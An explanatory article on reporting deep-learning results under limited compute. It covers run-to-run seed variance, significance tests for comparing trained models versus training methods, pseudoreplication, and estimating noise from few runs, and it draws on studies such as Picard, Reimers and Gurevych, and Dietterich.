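# Reporting single-seed results and significance markers in deep-learning comparisons when compute is limited

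## Why two runs of the same training code score differently

Machine-learning researchers usually compare two methods by training a neural network with each and scoring both networks on the same test set, a fixed collection of examples not used in training. A run is one complete training followed by its evaluation. Training involves random choices, so a second run of the same code produces different weights and usually a different score. Training large networks takes a lot of compute, and many papers report only one, three or five runs per method. Readers then have to judge whether a gap between so few scores is due to the methods or to chance. Statistical tests can help, and results tables show their outcomes with significance markers (stars, daggers and bold numbers).

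Suppose a baseline scores 90.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten classes, and a new method scores 91.0%, with one run each. Both scores are single-seed point estimates, meaning they come without any measure of how they would vary over other runs. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained one nine-layer network 500 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Scores around 90.5% were about as common as scores around 91.0%, so the half-point difference between the two methods could also occur between two runs of the same method.

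Picard also repeated a shorter training with 10,000 seeds. The scores averaged 90.02 and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the best and worst of 50 seeds per network differed by roughly half a point, even though every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer trained from scratch. Picard remarks that selective conferences accept papers on gaps of this size. The CIFAR-10 network was weak for its time, about as accurate as the best networks of 2016, so its scores may vary somewhat more than a stronger network's.

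### What a seed fixes

A program generates random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Training code uses these numbers to set the network's initial weights and to shuffle the training examples, which are then fed to the network in small batches. It often also uses them to alter the examples, such as by flipping or cropping an image (data augmentation), and it may use them to choose which parts of the network to switch off at each step (dropout).

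Two further sources of variation lie partly outside the training run. One is the split of the data into training and test sets, since a different split would have given a different score. The other is the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Researchers usually choose these by trying many values and keeping the best, and a second search may produce different values.

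The code determines how many of these choices a seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, and the published ± figures cover only variation from initialisation and dropout. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find things on a computer screen, the seed determined the 8,000 training prompts, their order and the model's sampled attempts, while the starting weights were byte-identical across runs. Both papers report three seeds, but their standard deviations measure different sources of variation.

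Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change from one execution to the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order matters because the numbers are rounded. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. These rounding differences can affect evaluation too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a measurement on one 7-billion-parameter model in which batch size, number of processors and processor generation together moved accuracy by up to nine points with the weights fixed.

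### Why a tiny difference is enough

Rounding noise alone can make accuracy vary about as much between runs as a new set of initial weights does. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each source. The standard deviation of accuracy (defined in the worked example below) was 0.23 percentage points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding noise from the processor's software library. It was 0.26 when all the sources varied at once.

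They then changed a single weight, before training, by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network scored 41.27% and the original 30.85%. By the end of training both scored near 90%, but over 100 such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much spread in scores as any other source of variation. Training magnifies small differences, so even the smallest source produces nearly the full spread.

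The variation caused by the initial weights overlaps with the variation caused by the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model over five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 with only the initial weights varying, 0.0072 with only the data order varying, and 0.0082 with both varying. If the two sources acted independently, their variances (squared standard deviations) would add up, and the standard deviation with both varying would be about 0.0105. Fixing the data order while the initial weights still vary therefore reduces the spread very little, from 0.0082 to 0.0076.

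Studies have found different effects of rounding noise on scores. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained one image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only rounding noise from the hardware remained. They scored it by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones. The weights drifted apart by 5 to 6% of their size, but the score's standard deviation was only 0.05, against 0.44 when all the seeds varied. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the same kind of noise caused nearly as much variation in scores as all the other sources combined. The two studies used different networks, training losses and metrics, so neither result can be assumed to hold in a third setting.

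### How large the spread is

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest early measurement of this variation. Its networks are small by present standards, but its design is still worth knowing. The study covered five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and predicting how peptides bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of variation, Bouthillier and colleagues reseeded the training 200 times and kept all other sources fixed. To imitate a fresh sample of data, they drew training sets at random, with replacement, from the available data and tested on the examples not drawn.

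Data sampling caused the most variance. Initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Hyperparameter search, repeated 20 times for each search method with 200 trials each time, added on average as much variance as the initial weights. So the common practice of changing only the initial weights between runs omits the largest source of variance.

In two recent papers on quite different systems, changing the data affected scores more than changing the training seed alone. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, using every combination of three independent draws of training data and eight seeds. The data draw explained about 16 to 22% of the variance on two of the tasks and 48% on the hardest, while the training seed explained at most 10% on any task.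 In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), two seeds held out the same test problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. A third seed held out different problems, and the score changed by 11.0 points. With only five to ten problems per domain, the split was bound to affect the score.

The seed's effect varies greatly between settings. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds, which changed only the starting values of the small added weight matrices and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

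Other large models look far calmer. A 3-billion-parameter language model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over its benchmarks. Three reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5. (The standard deviations in these two rows of the table follow from the three scores.)

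| Setting | Runs | Standard deviation, points | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training (Picard) | 10,000 | 0.23 | 89.01 to 90.83 |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet50 (Picard) | 50 | 0.10 | 75.25 to 75.69 |
| 3B language model, benchmark average (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining*) | 3 | 0.25 | 54.0 to 54.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, average (*Bringing Value Models Back*) | 3 | 0.40 | 49.5 to 50.2 |
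| 35B model fine-tuned in Greek (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 3 | 4.4 | 68.7 to 76.4 |

Differences between runs can look small partly because scores are averaged over several benchmarks. In the mathematics runs, the average changed by 0.7 points, but the score on one contest, AIME 2024, changed by 2.3. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the initial weights or data order shifts scores by 2 to 4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word pieces), a usual size for academic work. The variation also depends on the task. Over five fine-tuning seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on RTE, a textual-entailment task, and 0.3 on QQP, a duplicate-question task (variances of 18.22 and 0.07).

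Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained image classifiers and forecasting models 18,600 times, with 100 seeds per experiment, and found no systematic link between a model's size and the spread of its scores between runs. Longer training greatly reduced the spread for some models. A 20-layer image network had a range of 11.04 points after 10 passes through the data and 1.18 after 200. But for Autoformer, a forecasting model, the range roughly tripled over ten passes as its average error rose.

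For well-trained image classifiers, hardly any of this spread is a real difference in quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Their lead on the first half came from getting more of its borderline images right, and almost none of it carried over to new images. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was a twentieth of the variance in test scores.

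A single run is still not enough, because papers publish test scores, and those vary between runs. Jordan also names exceptions in which runs do differ in quality: training cut short, unstable fine-tuning of a large language model, and test data unlike the training data. The Greek model looks like such an exception. In its bad run, the logic score fell from about 55 to 35.6, and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

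### The statistical terms, on six scores

Suppose the baseline from the opening case scored 90.5, 90.7 and 90.9 in three runs, and the new method scored 91.0, 91.2 and 91.4 in three more. The means are 90.7 and 91.2, so the difference is again 0.5.

The run-to-run standard deviation, σ, is the spread of a method's score over independent runs that differ only in their random choices. We estimate it from the available runs as *s*. To calculate *s*, we add up the squared distances of the scores from their mean, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. This gives √((0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 2) = 0.20 for the baseline and the same value for the new method.

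The standard error describes how much a mean, rather than a single score, would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. It equals *s*/√*n* for *n* runs, here 0.20/√3, or 0.12. The difference between the two means has a larger standard error, 0.16, because both means vary.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. Here it is 0.5 plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 0.05 to 0.95. The multiplier would be 1.96 with hundreds of runs, but it is larger here because six scores give only a rough estimate of σ. The new method is probably better, by anything from almost nothing to almost a full point.

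The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the methods did not differ. For these six scores it is about 0.04. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the methods are equal.

Many researchers call a difference significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. Under that rule, two equally good methods will appear to differ in one comparison out of twenty, a false positive. Missing a difference that exists is a false negative. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. If σ is 0.20 and the true difference is 0.5, three runs per method give a power of roughly 64%. If the true difference is 0.2, the power drops to about one in six.

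These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen rejected that assumption for 12 of 28 sets of image-classification scores, where the departures were mostly mild, and for 59 of 94 sets of forecasting scores, where they were often serious.

One run per method is not enough to estimate σ, the standard deviation between runs, but one can use an estimate from another study. If σ is 0.20, as in Picard's longer training, the gap between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.28, and about one pair in thirteen will differ by 0.5 or more. Picard is right that the seed alone can explain the opening case, although a gap that large would be fairly uncommon.

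### Why runs are scarce, and what a fixed seed does not repair

Running each of two methods five times takes ten training runs instead of two, and halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a reliable test would need about 11 seeds per method for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not run that many in either case. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of web data for pre-training, measured seed variance only on its smallest model, of 400 million parameters, because of the compute required. Repeating the hyperparameter search as well takes even more compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 evaluations with a new search each time, and 21 hours when they reused the settings from one search.

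Many papers fix the seed and publish it with the code so that others can check the result and trace bugs. But repeating a run with the same seed doesn't show how the score would change with other seeds. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared an agent with memory to one without in a small grid world, on a setup where rerunning a seed reproduces the weights bit for bit. In a three-seed pilot, the agent with memory led by 17 to 42 points depending on the seed, and anyone could have reproduced either figure exactly. In the full study, with 30 seeds, the gap was 25 points.

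Using the same seed for two methods does not give them equal luck, because the new method changes the network or its training. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in one weight is enough to make training follow a different path.

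## Deciding what the comparison is about: a trained model, a training method or a set of tasks

A paper that reports 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new method and 90.5% for a baseline could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that one trained network beats the other. A stronger claim is that the new method beats the baseline on CIFAR-10, so anyone who trains both again should expect the same order. The strongest is that the method is better across image-classification tasks, including untested ones.

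Each claim requires a different unit of replication, which is whatever the experimenter repeats independently and a test can therefore generalise over. A paper can have thousands of one unit and only one of another. For example, a paper that trains each method once and evaluates it on CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images but only one run per method.

| Claim | Unit of replication | What one run per method can support |
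|---|---|---|
| This trained model beats that one | Test items | The whole claim, for items like those in the test set |
| This method beats that one on this task | Runs | Very little, unless an estimate of run-to-run noise comes from elsewhere |
| This method is better across tasks | Datasets | The claim, given separate training on each of enough datasets, but no winner on any single one |

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier, so it wants the best classifier. An email program that learns to recognize junk mail is trained separately on each customer's mail, so its maker wants the best learning algorithm. Most research papers also propose methods, but many of them use statistics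 suited to comparing individual trained classifiers.

### Testing two trained models on the same items

McNemar's test compares two trained models using only the test items on which one is right and the other wrong. Let *a* be the number of items that only the new model gets right, and *b* the number that only the baseline gets right. If the models were equally accurate on the whole population of such items, *a* and *b* would be about equal. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives the statistic as (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*). A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. (Dietterich's version subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring, which makes it slightly more cautious.)

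In the opening case, the new network gets 50 more images right than the baseline. The difference is significant if *a* is 300 and *b* is 250, which gives a statistic of 2,500/550, or 4.5, but not if *a* is 500 and *b* is 450, which gives 2.6. The two scores in a results table are the same in both cases, so readers need the predictions for each item to check the test.

The paired bootstrap serves the same purpose for metrics that are not simple counts. A program draws test items at random, with replacement, to build a new test set of the original size, then computes the difference between the two models' scores on it. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The share of resamples in which the difference has the opposite sign from the one on the original test set serves as a one-sided p-value.

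Each test is sound for the claim it addresses. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a hospital choosing software cares about the performance of the trained algorithm it will use, not about how another training run would have turned out. The same is true of anyone choosing between two sets of downloadable weights. One run per method is enough in these cases because the trained models themselves are being compared.

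### False positives when the claim is about methods

The trouble starts when a paper takes a significant item-level test as evidence about the methods. The gap between two single-run scores has three parts: the real difference between the methods, the luck of the two runs, and the luck of which items are in the test set. An item-level test measures only the luck of the items. If luck in training adds as much variance to the gap as luck in the items, two runs of the same method will differ "significantly" about 17% of the time instead of 5%. If it adds three times as much, the rate is about 33%. (These figures assume normally distributed scores.)

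Experimenters can measure a significance test's false-positive rate by comparing a method with itself. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, did this on seven tasks in which a network labels the words of a text, for example as names of people or places. For each task, they trained one recurrent network 100,000 times with different seeds and randomly assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to an identical "approach B". They then paired models from the two approaches and ran a bootstrap test over the test items on each pair. They also tried a common refinement, in which they trained 50 models per approach and compared only the model from each that scored best on a separate development set. Finally, they compared 25 runs of one approach with 25 of the other, using the runs' scores as the data.

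| Task | One run each | Best of 50 each | 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, events | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| CoNLL 2000, phrases | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| TempEval 3, events | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

The table shows how often Reimers and Gurevych found p < 0.05 between identical methods. The last column uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads. On the ACE events task, a gap of about 2 points was typically enough for significance, but one same-method pair in twenty differed by more than 4.3 points. Picking the best of 50 models helped only a little, because development scores predicted test scores poorly.

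The problem extends beyond these old, small networks. Bosma and colleagues retrained published systems for detecting prostate cancer, pancreatic cancer and malignant lung nodules, seven to ten times each. Every system was already an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks, which should make its scores vary less between retrainings. A paired bootstrap over patients still gave p < 0.05 in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%) between retrainings of the same system, and p < 0.001 in three of them. The 15% is a rough figure because the 174 comparisons came from only 24 trained ensembles and counted each pair in both directions. Their 95% interval of 10 to 20% is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent.

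They also calculated that the winner of a prostate-cancer challenge would have a 38% chance of winning again if every team retrained, assuming that every entry varied between trainings as much as their own system. The leaderboard correctly ranks the trained models on its test set, but it is weak evidence about whose method is best.

*Fewer Steps, Better Plans* (Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect without any retraining, in models that plan a robot's route by predicting what its camera would see. Each evaluation draws candidate routes and sampling noise at random, so it has its own seed. The paper tested 243 comparisons whose true difference was zero, each over 500 items. Twenty-one came out significant, where a correct test would give about twelve. The count was 9 of 24 for differences between models on one indoor dataset. The comparisons share data, so these rates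 are only approximate. Because of these results, Chen and colleagues averaged over three evaluation seeds wherever they had them.

A single run can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on the majority vote among its own answers and counted how many of 175 problems it gained and lost. With one seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11. With two others it had net losses, gaining 19 and losing 29 in one run, and gaining 18 and losing 24 in the other.

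Adding test items does not remove the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports a simulation of two equally good methods scored on a shared test set of 4,000 items. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, and the 95% confidence intervals were computed by resampling items only. When seeds moved the AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.01, those intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve. Extra runs brought the estimated difference closer to the truth, but they also narrowed the interval, which still left out the variation between runs.

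How misleading an item-level test is therefore depends on how much runs differ in real quality. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks differed so little that an item-level test between two of them would give a false positive about 6% of the time, barely above the nominal 5%. Runs of the Greek reasoning model differed much more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the item-sampling error of their 1,000-question benchmark at ±3.4 points and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

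Dietterich concluded that McNemar's test is the only one of five with an acceptable false-positive rate for algorithms that can run only once. But he warned that the test does not measure variation from the training set or from randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's random starting weights, and should be used only where both are small. A paper with one run per method could use an item-level test such as McNemar's to support a claim about methods if someone had shown that runs of a very similar network hardly differ in quality. Without that measurement, the claim should cover only the two trained models.

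### Resampling runs and items together

With several runs per method, the analysis can include both kinds of luck. Write σ² for the variance between runs in true quality and *v* for the variance that a finite test set adds to each score. If each of two methods has *n* runs, and each run has its own fresh test set, then in Knopov and Shvai's model the difference between the two means has variance

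2(σ² + *v*) / *n*.

More runs shrink both parts, while more test items shrink only *v*. In one of their settings σ is 0.01 and *v* is about 0.0000116, with 20,000 test items. Ten times as many items would lower the standard deviation of a single score from 0.0106 to 0.0101. Doubling the runs would cut the standard error of the comparison by 29%.

The spread of the run scores already reflects both σ² and *v*, so an ordinary significance test on those scores doesn't need to treat items separately. Usually, however, all runs share one test set. The significance test is still valid, but it then supports only the claim that the new method does better on average on these 10,000 images. Many benchmark comparisons are meant to show only this. A claim about new images of the same kind must also account for the choice of items.

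Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times from scratch to separate what is true of one set of weights from what is true of the training procedure. Their paper, *The MultiBERTs*, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure for estimating the uncertainty that comes from both the training runs and the test items. Each round draws runs with replacement, separately draws test items with replacement, and averages the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn items. If each run of the new method starts from a particular run of the baseline, both methods use the same drawn runs. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, the procedure draws from each set separately. The spread of the results over many rounds gives the estimate of uncertainty. Knopov and Shvai's two-level bootstrap follows the same plan.

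One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. One continued training existing models on altered text, and the other trained new models on it from scratch. The second had a lower bias score across 60 occupations, 0.19 against 0.26.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
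| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |

Sellam and colleagues consider the two lower values overconfident, which is correct for a general claim about the training procedures. The 0.005 is still reasonable for the narrower question of whether training from the start gives less bias on these particular 60 occupations. Their data support that narrower claim but do not settle whether the advantage would hold for other occupations.

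The two-level bootstrap needs more than two or three runs per method. When Knopov and Shvai made seed noise dominant, its nominal 95% interval covered the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per method, and 94 to 95% with five to eight. When runs agreed more closely on individual items, coverage at two runs fell to 72.5%. With so few runs, the interval can be too narrow. If item noise is negligible, the two-run interval extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other. It therefore excludes zero whenever both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, which happens one time in three when the methods are equal. When item noise dominates, the interval is instead too wide.

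With one run per method, resampling the runs always returns the same run, so the two-level bootstrap becomes an ordinary bootstrap over items. Often, a new method has several runs but the published baseline has only one score. In that case, Sellam and colleagues suggest computing an interval for the new method and reporting where the baseline's score falls relative to it. They recommend interpreting the result conservatively because the baseline's variation across runs is unknown.

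When Chen and colleagues resampled evaluation seeds as well as items, their standard errors grew by 35 to 43%. After correcting for the number of tests, they found seven of their twelve main comparisons significant when resampling only items and five when resampling both.

### One run on each of many datasets

When a claim covers a set of tasks, each task counts as one observation, so single runs become more useful. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended comparing two methods over many datasets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Each dataset contributes one number, the new method's score minus the baseline's. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The result is significant if the smaller sum is low enough. In Demšar's example, tuning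 one setting of a decision-tree learner gave rank sums of 93 in favour of tuning and 12 against, over 14 datasets. The smaller sum had to be 21 or less for significance at 0.05, so the improvement from tuning was significant.

The sample size in this test is the number of datasets, not the number of test items or repetitions on each dataset. But Demšar asked for reliable scores from enough experiments on each dataset, and the scores in the example were averages over several training runs, so his advice does not cover single runs. Dietterich had also objected to Wilcoxon and sign tests on single runs, because these tests ignore the uncertainty of each individual comparison.

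The objection is right about individual datasets, but the overall test is still valid. Suppose the measured advantage of the new method on a dataset is the sum of an overall advantage, an effect specific to that dataset, and the luck of the two runs. Luck varies between datasets, so it adds to the spread of the differences, and the test judges the differences against that spread. If the two methods are equally good on a dataset, luck is as likely to favour one as the other. Noisy runs therefore make a real advantage harder to detect, but they do not make false positives more common.

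Extra datasets can be a better use of compute than extra runs. Suppose one method's advantage over another varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points for each method. With ten datasets and five runs per method on each, the average advantage has a standard error of 0.10 points. With twenty datasets and one run per method on each, the standard error is 0.09 points, and training takes two-fifths of the compute if every dataset needs the same amount per run.

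Such a design cannot show which method is better on any one dataset. If the new method wins on 17 of 20 datasets, some of the 17 wins and some of the three losses are probably due to chance. A paper that explains why the method fails on those three may be explaining noise. Counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own dataset does not help either. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all 1,000 of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. Any single win could be due to chance, but all 1,000 could not plausibly be, and counting only significant wins would discard all of that evidence.

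The test has conditions, and deep-learning papers often break them:

- **Enough datasets.** With five datasets, the lowest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon test can return is 0.0625, even if the new method wins on all of them. Six is the minimum for a result below 0.05.
- **Comparable differences.** The test treats a 3-point gain on one dataset as stronger evidence than a 1-point gain on another. This is doubtful if one dataset is scored by accuracy and the other by error in degrees.
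- **Symmetric noise.** If one method occasionally collapses during training and the other never does, luck no longer favours both sides equally.
- **Independent datasets.** Several benchmarks built from the same source, or testing nearly the same skill, count for less than their number.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet for language models. A laboratory usually trains one model per method and scores it on many benchmarks, so a lucky run can raise many of the scores at once. A test over the benchmarks then supports a claim about the two trained models across tasks, but not about the methods. Related benchmarks weaken even that claim. If the differences on *k* benchmarks have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, they give about as much information about the mean difference as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, ten benchmarks with an average correlation of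 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent benchmarks.

Even a long list of independent datasets is only a sample of possible datasets. If researchers chose benchmarks on which their method was likely to do well, the test result generalises only to other benchmarks chosen that way. Resampling within the chosen datasets cannot reveal this selection bias.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

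*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating observations as independent when they are not. In its example, a million data packets from one run of a simulated computer network share one layout and one seed, so they count as one replicate. A formula that treats them as a million independent observations gives an interval that is far too narrow. The remedy is to reduce the related observations to one value per replicate before testing. Researchers can make the same mistake in several ways in training experiments.

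**Pooling seeds and datasets.** Suppose a paper trains both methods on five datasets with three seeds each. The new method's average advantages are 1.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 points. On each dataset, one seed gives the average, one gives 0.1 more and one gives 0.1 less. An ordinary paired test on all fifteen differences would ignore which dataset each came from.

| Data given to the test | Pairs | Wilcoxon p-value | Paired t-test p-value |
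|---|---|---|---|
| One average per dataset | 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| All seeds and datasets pooled | 15 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The extra seeds have added almost no information about how the advantage varies between datasets, yet the p-value is about thirty times smaller. In the extreme case where the three seeds on each dataset agree exactly, a t-test on the fifteen values would give a significant result 32% of the time even if neither method had an average advantage across tasks.

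The results from these seeds still allow an author to claim with confidence that the new method is better on average over these five datasets, by 0.6 ± 0.06 points. The author should say that the claim is limited to these datasets, because the method may not be better on a sixth.

Many papers evaluate a model repeatedly during training and plot the scores as a curve. If one model's curve lies above another's at all 20 checkpoints, a Wilcoxon test on the 20 differences gives a p-value of about 0.000002. But these differences come from only two runs, and a run with a lucky start may stay ahead throughout. Two recent papers handle this correctly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) averages over each seed's checkpoints before comparing seeds, and notes that its 200 evaluation questions do not count as separate training seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in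 language models* (2026) treats the checkpoints of a run as repeated measurements and groups them by run when calculating standard errors.

Suppose two models differ by 0.1 points and the differences across bootstrap resamples have a standard deviation of 0.3. That standard deviation is already the standard error, so the observed difference is only a third of a standard error and is not significant. Running a t-test on 1,000 resampled differences, as if they were 1,000 experiments, divides 0.3 by the square root of 1,000 and gives a *t* of about 10.5. With 10,000 resamples, *t* would be about 33. Drawing enough resamples would therefore make any nonzero difference appear significant.

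Resampling a handful of runs has a related weakness, even when the author reads the interval correctly. If all four of a paper's paired differences are positive, every resample has a positive mean, so the bootstrap interval must exclude zero. Yet four positive differences out of four would occur by chance one time in sixteen. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which compares training sets for a litter detector using four matched seeds, reports such intervals with the right caution. It describes them as the variation among those four runs, warns against reading the exclusion of zero as a significance test, and plots the value for each seed.

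## Estimating run-to-run noise from few runs or one

A gap between two methods' scores means little unless we know σ, the standard deviation of scores between runs. Three or five runs per method give only a rough estimate, *s*, and one run gives none. Researchers with one run per method can instead estimate σ from the other rows of their table, published experiments, a smaller model, or the last part of a single run. Any of these estimates can be off by a factor of two, and some are nearly always too low.

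### How far *s* can be from σ

If scores follow a normal distribution, (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38, so the 95% confidence interval for σ is √(2/7.38) to √(2/0.051) times *s*, or 0.52*s* to 6.3*s*.

| Runs | 95% interval for σ, in multiples of *s* | Interval if *s* = 0.3 points |
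|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.13 to 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.24 to 0.40 |

Underestimates are the bigger worry because they make chance differences look real. With three runs, *s* is below σ 63% of the time and below half of σ 22% of the time. With five runs, *s* is still below half of σ 9% of the time.

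The Greek reasoning model from the opening section had *s* = 4.4 points over three runs, so its σ could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used 4.4 to calculate that each method needs 11 seeds. The number of seeds needed grows with σ², so over that range of σ it could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

Their scores also may not be normally distributed. They interpret the single low score as a failure that happens in roughly one run in three. But one failure in three runs is weak evidence about the rate, with a 95% interval from 1% to 91%. If the true rate is one in three, another team with three runs would see no failure 30% of the time, and would then probably report a very small *s*. When training sometimes collapses, the share of failed runs and the spread among the others are more informative than a single σ.

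### Pooling across methods, or repeating only the baseline

A results table often contains more information about σ than any one of its rows. Suppose six methods have three runs each. If they all have the same σ, one can average their variances, weighting each by its degrees of freedom:

*s*²(pooled) = Σ(*nᵢ* − 1)*sᵢ*² / Σ(*nᵢ* − 1).

The pooled estimate has 12 degrees of freedom instead of 2, and the interval for σ shrinks from 0.52–6.3 times *s* to 0.72–1.65 times *s*. Methods with only two runs also help, since ten of them give 10 degrees of freedom. The pooled estimate is the square root of the average variance. Averaging the standard deviations instead gives a value that is too low, by about 11% with three runs per method and 20% with two.

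Pooling assumes that the methods are equally noisy, which can be true for one metric and false for another. Reveron-Fonseca ran 30 seeds each for an agent with memory and one without. The standard deviations of final success were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so pooling would have been fine. For the area under the learning curve, the confidence interval of the agent with memory was about 1.7 times as wide as the other's. When runs were scored only on whether they had learned the task, 26 of 30 passed with memory and none of 30 passed without it, so only the agent with memory had any variance.

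A more extreme form of pooling is to repeat only the baseline, for example by training it five times and the new method once, and to assume that both have the same σ. This is useful when the new method takes a lot of compute to train or when the baseline's runs already exist. It is also the riskiest form of pooling, because the assumption can't be checked with only one run of the new method.

### Borrowing a published spread

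Other groups have sometimes trained the same kind of model many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and data order between runs, and released about 7,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Anyone can therefore estimate σ on a benchmark by scoring the ten finished models of one size, without training any themselves.

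Accuracy was broadly consistent across seeds at each size, with two exceptions described below, but individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found only about 0.5 at the end of training. Two runs with similar accuracy can therefore get many different questions right.

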